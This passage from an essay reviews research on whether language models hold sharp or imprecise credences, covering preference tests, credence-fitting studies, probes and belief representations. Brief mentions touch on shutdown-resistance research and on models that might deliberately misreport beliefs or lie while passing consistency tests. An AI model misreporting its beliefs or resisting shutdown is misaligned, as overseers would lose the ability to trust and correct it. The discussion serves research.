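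An experimenter can test for this by keeping the structure of the problem and changing everything else, for example by replacing the balls with late and punctual shipments. The experimenter can also vary the known chance. A model that has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.6 for each colour and maximises its lowest chance of winning should prefer a known urn with 45 winning balls out of 100 to the unknown urn, but not one with 35. Showing the model a long series of draws from the unknown urn should narrow the set and move the point at which it switches urns closer to 50. If the model merely repeats a familiar answer, there is no reason to expect its choices to follow these changes so closely.

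### Offering a model the chance not to choose

A forced choice between "A" and "B" gives a model no way to indicate that it has no preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it tested. Its completeness index measures only whether the answer is one of the options offered, so a model that chose among them at random would get a perfect score. Some models that scored well treated two identical portfolios differently.

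Tak and colleagues tested completeness in a way that a model could fail. They offered "Indifferent" as a third answer and asked each question twice, with the options in both orders. They counted it as a failure if a model said that the options were incomparable or if its choice changed with the order. A failure could therefore reflect a lack of preference or a habit of picking whichever option comes first. "Indifferent" is also hard to interpret. When Qwen3-4B was asked to choose between $20 and $30, it spent much of its reasoning on whether to answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but eventually chose the $30.

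*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) gave 24 language models the option of answering "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave these two answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. In concrete dilemmas that called for choosing an action, the Llama models usually chose one, but versions of Mistral-3-8B almost never did. When models could give neutral answers about values in the abstract, rankings based on the remaining comparisons better predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that models forced to choose between values often have only a weak preference or none.

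But "Depends" is often the correct answer to a vague question. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy may depend on whose secret it is, and a model that says so could still rank every specific case. These answers also don't concern belief. To test belief, an experimenter could offer a model the lateness contract or a lottery ticket for the same prize, and allow it to leave the choice to a random draw, as Halevy and colleagues did with people.

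The experiment closest to a small-improvement test also concerns values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They made models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed on an outcome and alternative if it never chose a better version of the outcome less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

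Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as incoherence, but a model with incomplete preferences could pass or fail their test. A model that has not ranked an outcome against the alternative might choose all seven versions equally often, which counts as a pass, or its choices might fluctuate, which counts as a failure. To detect incompleteness, one would look for a model that reliably prefers the improved version to the original but chooses each equally often over the alternative. Even that would show only an incomplete preference between outcomes, because the model was never asked to bet on anything uncertain.

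Developers can also create missing preferences deliberately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in simple grid environments to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. The researchers measure success by how evenly an agent randomises among the available lengths:

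Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

When a run can have two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while an agent that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47. An indifferent agent could also score 1, so this measure alone doesn't show that the agent's preferences are incomplete. If they are, they are incomplete about how long the run lasts, and the agent may still have exact credences about everything in its environment.

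Other experiments test whether models can recognise incomplete preferences in *someone else*. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B about agents who had ranked only some of the options. When the description of an agent didn't settle the answer, accuracy fell sharply, in several settings to nearly zero. For example, all four models usually assumed that an agent would prefer whichever bundle contained its single favourite item, even if that was the bundle's only item and the other bundle had 20. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude-4.5-Sonnet to choose that answer when the information was sufficient. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) adds that a gap in someone's preferences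 may not affect what a model should do for them, since one action may be acceptable however the gap is filled.

A model makes these mistakes by inferring more about another agent than the description supports. This is a failure of reasoning that could occur whatever the model's own preferences or credences are like. A model could wrongly complete a customer's ranking and still have no exact credence about a shipment, or it could answer every such question correctly and have a credence of exactly 0.55.

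## Studies that fit a single credence to a language model

Several studies from 2026 assume that a language model has one credence in each case, then estimate or test that credence. They provide some of the best data on how consistently models act on their beliefs. They were not designed to look for imprecise credences, but their results would still be evidence against imprecision if their methods could have detected it.

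### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it judged from the materials of a social science experiment whether one group's average result would be higher than the other's.

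The researchers collected 16 answers to each case, each from a separate prompt. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose among five categories, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four break-even points from 5% to 33.3%, presenting each as a rule to act above a certain probability, as a bet, and as a pair of costs for false alarms and missed cases.

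Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the language model's degree of belief. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and decisions follow a logit rule:

logit Pr(act) = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Each decision prompt has its own a and b. Because b is positive, a higher z makes acting more likely. The model's threshold for a prompt is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not, and b measures how abruptly it switches there. If the threshold is 0.2 and z is 0.3, the model acts 75% of the time when b is 2, but more than 99% of the time when b is 10.

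To test the assumption, Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from some of the cases and made predictions about others. They estimated z for each new case from its three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They scored the predictions partly by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, predictions from the single stated probability performed more than 90% as well as predictions from all the other answers together.

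For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the fitting left out one way of presenting the decisions or a whole domain. This is strong evidence that one number per case summarizes much of what these models do, but weaker evidence that their credences are sharp.

The method produces a probability distribution over z for each case. The equations give every case exactly one value of z, so the distribution can only represent the observer's uncertainty about that value. A wide distribution therefore does not show that the credence is imprecise, and with enough data the distribution would become narrow even if the credence were imprecise.

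Suppose the delivery system has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 and draws a new member from it for each offer. An observer fits a single credence to the system's choices, using the earlier logit model with β at 7.5. If the system accepts about half of 900 offers at a price of 55, the observer's 95% range for the credence is only about 0.54 to 0.56. The credal set is still 0.3 wide, but the fitted model treats that width as noise.

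### What a second hidden number could have detected

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers. The second could raise or lower the probability of acting on any decision prompt, so it could have represented something like the width of a credal set. Adding it barely changed predictive performance in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain.

This does count against some kinds of imprecision. Consider a cautious system that reports the middle of its credal set as its probability, but accepts a bet only if no member of the set implies an expected loss. It would treat these two patients differently:

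| Patient | Credal set | Stated probability | Accepts a bet that breaks even at 33.3%? | At 20%? | At 10%? | At 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.30 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.30 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the models report the midpoint of a credal set and bet on its lower probability. If many cases had the same midpoint but very different widths, one number could not account for both the reports and the bets, and adding a second number for the width should have improved the predictions. The result therefore makes it less likely that the models both behave this way and have credal sets whose widths vary so much.

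A cautious system could still escape detection, because a sharp credence of 0.12 leads to the same four bets as the second patient's credal set. Only the three probability judgments conflict with that single number. To tell the two systems apart, the observer has to offer the other side of a bet. The other side of the 20% bet wins 1 if the patient is healthy and loses 4 if the patient is ill. With a credence of 0.12, its expected gain is 0.4, so the sharp system accepts. For the credal set, the expected gain runs from 0.4 down to −1.4, so the cautious system declines. Smolin and Wilder offered bets only on the event, never against it, so their experiment had no buying and selling prices to compare. Each decision prompt had only two answers, so a model could not hand the decision to someone else.

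Imprecision is harder still to detect if every credal set has the same width. If the lower probability is always 0.1 below the midpoint, the system accepts the 20% bet whenever the midpoint is at least 0.3. The fitted threshold for that bet then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and a single hidden number still explains the system's choices. The weaker models' higher thresholds for bets might therefore reflect risk aversion, or equally a cautious policy with credal sets of similar width.

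A second number also doesn't help if the system draws a new member of its set for each decision. A wider set then makes the decisions more variable without consistently favouring either answer, while the second number can only shift the probability of acting. How abruptly the system switches from not acting to acting is more informative. The strongest models came close to always acting above a threshold and never below it, which a system drawing from wide credal sets would not do. For those models, the data are good evidence against wide sets with random draws, but not against wide sets with a consistent policy of caution.

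### One imprecise model or many sharp instances

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were prompted to reason before answering. Each of the 16 answers to a case came from a separate conversation, so each followed different reasoning. The fitted z is therefore what the 16 instances have in common, and it may not be the exact credence of any of them.

In the experiment described earlier, Smolin and Wilder tested two models on 30 cases per domain. For each case, a model wrote five separate stretches of reasoning without having to commit to a number, then continued each stretch five times to give a probability, which made 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation in stated probabilities depended on which stretch came before, and the other half was among answers that followed the same stretch.

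About half of the variance in the answers was between stretches of reasoning. It would have been all of the variance if each stretch had led to one exact credence that every copy reported perfectly, and almost none if the reasoning had made no difference. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%, so if the pooled answers to a case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the answers that follow a single stretch still have one of about 7.

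In a second experiment, each model wrote 20 stretches per case and answered all 16 prompts after each one. Smolin and Wilder used some of these answers to predict others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers came from the same stretch. But answers from a different stretch still had some predictive value, so instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs about the same case.

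The variation between stretches of reasoning seems to come from different instances having different credences, because copies that share some reasoning tend to agree in both their reports and their decisions. The variation within a stretch is harder to interpret. The final prompt again asked for reasoning before the answer, so copies that were identical at the branch could reason differently before stating a number. Each might end with a sharp credence that it did not have when the experimenters copied it.

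Before any reasoning, the model has only the patient's profile. Someone who accepts the permissibility reading might say that this state already permits several credences and that reasoning settles on one. Alternatively, the model may not yet have a credence about the patient, only a tendency to arrive at various credences once it starts to reason. An experimenter could ask the model for buying and selling prices without reasoning, and again after reasoning. If a gap between the prices disappeared with reasoning, and the model showed no such gap for known chances, the earlier state would be a good candidate for an imprecise credence. If the two prices were equal from the start and merely moved, reasoning would have replaced one sharp credence with another.

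### Estimating beliefs and utilities together

Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to fix the scale of z. An observer who has only choices must estimate beliefs and utilities together. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examines how much such an observer can learn. The method gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

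e^(α × expected utility)

The number α measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more reliably.

Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, and many combinations give the same result. Suppose the delivery system is considering a carrier whose shipment may arrive on time (utility 1), arrive late, or go missing (utility 0):

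| Credence in on time | Credence in late | Credence in missing | Utility of late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the system is more confident in the carrier but minds lateness more. These changes cancel out, so an observer could not tell which row is right from any number of choices between this carrier and a fixed alternative. The observer can learn more from choices among many carriers, because the utility of a late arrival has to be the same for all of them. But when Helzner simulated agents and tried to recover their parameters, the estimates of α were good, while those of beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain.

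Helzner programmed all the simulated agents with exact credences, but an observer would still have found a wide range of credences that fitted their choices. A wide range is therefore no evidence that an agent's credence is imprecise, even when the observer has dozens of the agent's choices and the right theory of how the agent makes them.

Gambles with known chances can help identify the utilities, because the utilities are the only unknowns in their expected utility. If the delivery system prefers a guaranteed late arrival to an even chance of arriving on time or going missing, its utility for late is above 0.5. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied collection of such gambles determines the utilities in principle. In the simulations, however, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with known-chance gambles narrowed the range of estimated utilities by only about 0.8%, and the estimates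 were no more accurate.

Noisy choices explain much of this. In the simulations, the sensitivity α was typically around 1. An agent with that sensitivity, choosing between a certain late arrival and an even chance of the two extremes, picks the late arrival 52.5% of the time if its utility for late is 0.6 and 47.5% of the time if it is 0.4. That is a difference of about one choice in 25. With α at 20, the figures would be 88% and 12%, and 25 choices would easily be enough to tell the two utilities apart. Helzner also notes that the simulations did not use the most informative gambles available, and suggests comparisons like this one.

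So adding known chances to a data set doesn't automatically separate belief from taste. The single-prize comparisons that Karni and Vierø recommend avoid the problem, because the observer doesn't have to estimate any utilities.

Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. In one task, the models chose among 30 insurance claims to investigate. In the other, they chose among 30 gambles on urns, some with known contents and some with unknown contents. Raising GPT-4o's sampling temperature reduced α in both tasks, but the results for Claude were inconclusive.

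The method could not determine the beliefs behind these choices. Helzner described each claim or gamble with 32 numbers derived from a model's written assessment of it, and assumed that beliefs were a function of those numbers. The function had 64 adjustable weights for the claims and 96 for the gambles, but 30 items provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, so further choices among the same items could never determine the weights. This limit of the experiment is not evidence that there is no fact about what the models believed. A design with the same 32 numbers per item would need at least 65 claims or 97 gambles to have a chance of determining the weights.

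### Why Levi's theory falls outside the method

Helzner states that the method applies only to theories that give each option a single value. On Levi's theory, two options can both be admissible without being equally good, and a single value for each could not represent that. If an agent follows Levi's theory, the method will still estimate α, beliefs and utilities from its choices, but the estimate would describe the sharp agent that most resembles it.

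Larger menus could reveal the difference. Under Helzner's choice rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same when a third becomes available. A delivery system with a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 may sometimes decline the lateness contract at 45 when nothing else is on offer. Under E-admissibility, it never declines once the mirror-image contract is also available at 45. The ratio of declining to buying the lateness contract then drops to zero, which violates Helzner's rule. A changing ratio isn't proof of a credal set, since sharp agents can depart from this rule too. Helzner's menus contained two, three or four items, but the analysis used one α for all of them and did not test for effects of menu size.

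The urn task could not reveal ambiguity aversion either, as Helzner points out. If a model avoids gambles with unknown chances, the method can explain this by attributing pessimistic beliefs about those gambles to it. It can do this for both a bet on black and a bet on the opposite colour from the same urn, because it fits the payout probabilities for each gamble separately and doesn't require the two sets to agree. It treats any choices that these beliefs cannot explain as noise, which lowers α. The method therefore fits a sharp credence even to the choices that most directly challenge one.

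### Testing a stated probability against actions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its actions. The tests do not estimate a hidden credence, and neither requires knowing the model's utilities.

The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses when it acts. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnoses the disease in some of them. If 40% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only 20% of the others, its actions reflect something about the patients that its report leaves out. The second test is whether, as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

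Yamin and colleagues prove that if a report passes both tests, some nearly rational agent could hold it as a belief and act just as the model does. They stress that passing means only that the tests have not refuted the report. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

The tests covered four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the model's action as well as its report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the requirement, and one violated it.

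A model with an imprecise credence might well fail the first test if it had to state one number, because the number would leave out part of its belief. But rounding a sharp credence would have the same effect. If a model has sharp credences of 0.26 and 0.34 but reports both as 0.3, its actions will reflect a difference that is missing from its reports. The failures therefore show that the stated number leaves out part of the belief, but not whether the full belief is a more exact number or a range.

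The models could also defer instead of making a diagnosis, which Yamin and colleagues treat as a third action with its own penalty. Deferring does not by itself show that a credence is imprecise, because an agent with a sharp credence also has good reason to defer when that penalty is low. If either mistake has a penalty of 10 and deferring has a penalty of 2, an agent with a sharp credence should defer whenever the credence is between 0.2 and 0.8.

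Raising the cost of deferral to 5.5 would better distinguish a sharp credence from an imprecise one. At a credence of 0.5, either diagnosis has an expected cost of 5, and at any other credence one of them costs less, so a sharp agent that minimises expected cost should never defer. But for a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7, the highest expected cost is 6 for diagnosing illness and 7 for diagnosing health, so a system that guards against the worst case would defer. A system that follows E-admissibility would not, because deferring isn't best under any credence in the set. The test works only if the model bases its choice on the stated costs, and not every model does.

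### How consistently models switch

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares models' stated probabilities with the thresholds at which their decisions switch. The models were given a table of past observations with up to five yes-or-no features and had to judge whether a new case would have a positive outcome. They also labelled the case positive or negative under nine pairs of costs, which set the break-even probability at values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model with a sharp credence of 0.55 should label the case positive at every threshold up to 0.5 and negative from 0.6 upwards.

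The table gives the proportion of cases in which the nine decisions had a single switch point like this:

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
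| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.878 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.453 | 0.445 |

These rates are easier to achieve than they seem. Suppose a system has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.7 and draws a new member of it for each decision. It always chooses "positive" at thresholds up to 0.4 and never does at 0.7 or above. Its decisions are out of order only if it chooses "negative" at 0.5 and "positive" at 0.6, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, so it would switch consistently in 89% of cases. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched consistently in every one of hundreds of cases, so it is very unlikely to be such a system. It could still have a credal set and follow a cautious or bold policy, which can also produce a single switch point.

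GPT-5.5 without reasoning had rates close to 89%, but another experiment in the same study suggests a simpler explanation than random draws. The researchers gave the model a probability and asked it only to choose an action. Without reasoning, it chose the action implied by the probability in 87.7% of cases. When it formed its own beliefs, its actions matched its stated beliefs in 87.0% of cases. Because the model was about as inconsistent when given an exact probability, its inconsistency probably comes from applying the costs. With medium reasoning, the figures were 100% and 98.4%.

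The task was also poorly suited to finding imprecision. The models received at least 50 observations from a process with an exact probability, and the frequency of positive outcomes in those observations matched that probability. Defenders of imprecise credence have in mind evidence like the contents of Elga's bag, not a table of frequencies. The study also compares stated and revealed beliefs only in cases with a single switch point. This restriction is sensible for the study's purpose, but it excludes the cases where an imprecise credence that led to varying choices would be most visible.

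### Training a model to act on one number

A model's stated probabilities and its decisions can also improve separately. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B only on its decisions greatly improved those decisions in weather forecasting and clinical tasks, but improved its stated probabilities much less. Training it only on stated probabilities improved them much more than its decisions. Neither kind of training made the model use the same probability in its statements and its decisions.

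In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to make coherent decisions. Before training, when the models gave short answers without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions conflicted with the probability stated in the same answer. Mentioning payoffs in the prompt also changed their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain, even though the evidence was the same.

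To make the training examples, Yamin and colleagues asked a model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. They then trained the model to state that average in decision problems and to choose the action it implied. They never corrected the average against the true outcome. Training made the stated probabilities much more stable. With worked reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of problems of a familiar kind, although models did worse when the payoffs had an unfamiliar structure.

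Such training could reveal a sharp credence that the model already had, or create one. Suppose the model's five answers about a shipment are 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70. If the model had a sharp credence and reported it with random errors, the average of 0.55 is a good estimate of that credence, and training teaches the model to report and use it properly. If the model had an imprecise credence and the answers were different members of its credal set, the average is a number that the researchers selected, and it might not be in the set. A model that answered 0.1 twice and 0.9 three times would learn to act on 0.58, which it had never given as an answer.

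The training examples would be the same whether or not the original model had a sharp credence, and either way the trained model would act consistently on one number. So its consistency is evidence about the trained model, not about the original. The contradictions before training suggest that no single number guided all of the original model's reports and decisions, but small models also make simple mistakes with costs. To find out whether the original model had a sharp credence, one would have to check whether its buying and selling prices were both close to the average before training.

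The improvements extended to five domains absent from training, so the models had not just memorized a number for each case. They seem to have learned in general to settle on a probability and keep to it. They may have learned to make better use of sharp credences they already had, or to form sharp credences where they had none.

Yamin and colleagues also trained models to recognise when they should not decide. In half of the problems, the prompt left out one or both of the costs, and the model was supposed to identify what was missing and make no decision. The best model identified the situation correctly in 99.7% of problems. Even when a model declined to decide, however, it had to state an exact probability, and the training gave it no way to say that the evidence was too thin to support one.

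## Internal states and training

Two systems can have the same gap between their buying and selling prices for different reasons, and an observer who can look inside them can search for those reasons directly. A system's training may also matter, because exact forecasts are much easier to reward than honest ranges.

### Two systems with the same prices

Suppose two delivery systems both buy the lateness contract at 40 or less, sell it at 70 or more, and otherwise don't trade. The margin system stores a probability of 0.55 for lateness and a safety margin of 0.15, and it trades only when the price differs from 55 by at least 15. The bounds system stores 0.40 for deciding whether to buy and 0.70 for deciding whether to sell.

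An experimenter who can edit the stored numbers can tell the systems apart:

| Edit | Margin system | Bounds system |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.05 to the first stored number | Buys at 45, sells at 75 | Buys at 45, sells at 70 |
| Add 0.05 to the second stored number | Buys at 35, sells at 75 | Buys at 40, sells at 75 |

A single edit can change both of the margin system's prices, but only one of the bounds system's. If the margin system applies the same margin to every contract, raising it to 0.20 will also change its prices for a bet on a fair coin from 35 and 65 to 30 and 70. Editing the bounds system's bounds for the shipment would not change its prices for the coin bet.

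A realist about representation can conclude that the margin system has a sharp credence of 0.55 and a cautious policy, while the bounds system has an imprecise credence, as long as the stored numbers function as beliefs. A dispositional interpretationist will object that an edit turns a system into a slightly different one, so the results in the table aren't among the original system's dispositions. On this view, if the original systems would choose alike in every situation, they have the same beliefs.

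These two systems would not choose alike in every situation, however. Suppose a dispatcher sends a message that is twice as likely if the shipment is late as if it is on time. By Bayes' rule, the message doubles the odds of lateness. The margin system applies the rule to 0.55 and keeps its margin, while the bounds system applies it to both bounds:

| Message | Margin system buys at | Margin system sells at | Bounds system buys at | Bounds system sells at |
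|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Twice as likely if late | 56 | 86 | 57 | 82 |
| Twenty times as likely if late | 81 | 111 | 93 | 98 |

After the strongest message, the margin system's selling price is 111 for a contract that can never pay more than 100. An interpretationist can therefore distinguish the two systems by their behaviour. The margin system's prices would always match the bounds system's only if it stored a separate margin for each contract and recalculated it after every message. The interpretationist and the realist would disagree only in that case.

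Even the realist might hesitate over that revised pair. The margin system's 0.55 is the midpoint of the bounds, and 0.15 is half the distance between them, so each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other. In ordinary software, the programmer's variables show which pair the system stores. A neural network has no labelled variables, only patterns across thousands of activations. If a researcher found two directions in activation space encoding the bounds, other directions in the same plane would encode the midpoint and the margin.

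How the rest of the network uses these values could still support one description. Suppose the parts that warn customers and choose carriers use only the midpoint, and only the trading rule uses the margin. Then the midpoint alone serves most of the functions of a credence. If every later computation uses both bounds, the case for calling the system's belief imprecise is stronger.

### What an internal quantity has to do

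A number inside a system can lie between 0 and 1 without being a credence, as the safety margin does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which is a matter of degree. They consider a researcher who uses a probe, a small separate model meant to read beliefs from a language model's activations.

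- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs should be mostly true on questions that the model ought to be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** they should roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and shouldn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output, as one would expect of a belief.

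Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is also insufficient, because properties such as "true and easy to verify online" can be almost as coherent as truth.

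To test whether a model uses an internal state, a researcher has to change that state and see what the model does. Marks and Tegmark, for example, altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checked whether the model then judged the statement false. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because what a model does with a belief depends on its other states. For example, a more accurate belief would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or to deceive them.

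Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. But an account of credences has to include response to evidence, which is what distinguished the margin system from the bounds system. An internal quantity is a good candidate for the delivery system's credence in lateness if a researcher can decode it, if it rises and falls appropriately as tracking reports come in, and if editing it changes the system's choices across many problems. A number that affected only the purchase of one contract would be better described as a maximum price.

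As they stand, the four standards suit sharp credences better than imprecise ones. A researcher who decoded the lower bounds for "late" and "on time", 0.4 and 0.3, might conclude that the representation was incoherent because they add up to only 0.7. The right check for a credal set is whether the *upper* bound for "late" and the lower bound for "on time" add up to 1, as 0.7 and 0.3 do.

### Belief states inside small transformers

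Some of the best evidence for internal quantities of this kind comes from small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained them on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows how the process works but sees only the tokens can give each hidden state a probability. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state, which changes with each new token x:

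new η(j) = Σᵢ η(i) × Pr(x, j | i) / Σᵢ η(i) × Pr(x | i)

Here η(i) is the old probability of hidden state i, and Pr(x, j | i) is the chance that the process emits x and moves to state j when it starts in i.

For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover the ideal observer's belief states from a transformer's 64 final-layer activations. They also studied a process in which different belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next token but not for later ones. The transformer represented these belief states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Next-token probabilities can therefore omit part of what a model represents about the future.

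Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, edited such representations. Their transformers learned to predict two simple agents that responded to each other's outputs, and a probe could decode a separate belief about each agent almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the model's belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original predictions and those of an ideal observer with the new belief. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. This kind of editing didn't work for some processes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, modifies ideal updating.

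Transformers can therefore have internal quantities that meet all three conditions: researchers can decode them, they change with evidence, and they drive predictions. In these experiments the quantities looked like sharp credences, but the researchers would have had difficulty finding anything else, because every process had exact probabilities. There was always one correct belief state, and the researchers fitted their probes to it. There is no such correct state for a delivery system that has read only a dispatcher's vague remark. Ehrlich and colleagues describe finding beliefs without a known correct answer as the pivotal next step.

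### Exact token probabilities

A language model's exact next-token probabilities do not show that its credences are exact. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that these probabilities concern how a text is likely to continue. They are assigned to tokens, whereas credences are assigned to propositions. A model might give "late" a probability of 0.1 after "The shipment will be" because many other words could follow, even if it is almost certain that the shipment will be late.

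A system with exact token probabilities can also behave like an imprecise believer. A system might draw a new member of its credal set for each offer and, as a result, buy at 50 two thirds of the time. The token "buy" would then have a probability of exactly 2/3, but the system would have no exact credence in lateness. The bounds system also does all its arithmetic with exact numbers.

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless think that token probabilities can be used to define a credence. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let A be the total probability of all answers that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed". Let D be the total for answers that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

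cr(p) = A / (A + D)

This gives an exact credence to any model with some probability of assenting or dissenting. Two delivery systems might respond to the question of whether a shipment will be late as follows:

| System | Assent | Dissent | "I can't tell" | Credence by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually answers | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Usually declines to answer | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

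Declining to answer is one of the few signs of suspended judgment that a yes-or-no question allows, though it doesn't prove that a credence is imprecise. The definition leaves out these refusals and yields a sharp number whatever the system is like, so the number is no evidence that the system's belief is sharp.

The definition doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model might have a credence of 0.55 that the shipment will be late and 0.60 that it will be on time, which Hofweber and colleagues would count as a failure of rationality. They also limit the definition to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

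### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models and whether such attributions are true. They defend three claims:

- **Semantic:** researchers generally mean these attributions literally, as statements about a model's actual degrees of confidence.
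- **Metaphysical:** it is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- **Epistemic:** even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may be unreliable, so most attributions could be false.

In support of the semantic claim, Keeling and Street note that researchers want models to report their confidence honestly, which is different from merely producing well-calibrated numbers. That distinction makes sense only if a model has some confidence to report.

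The metaphysical claim is about credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated space, but statistical patterns in text might also explain those abilities. Probes show that activations contain information about which statements are true, but Keeling and Street point out that desires could contain the same information if they happened to correlate with the truth. The probes also do not show that a model attaches a *number* to each proposition. If a model's beliefs resembled the bounds system's, it could have degrees of confidence even though every attribution of an exact credence to it was false.

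Keeling and Street are sceptical of three techniques for measuring a model's credences, including asking for its confidence and counting its answers over many trials. The confidence a model reports depends partly on a random draw. Counting answers reduces this problem, but the results depend on settings that the user chooses. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is about 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.60 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they see no clear mechanism to guarantee that the frequencies of answers reflect credences.

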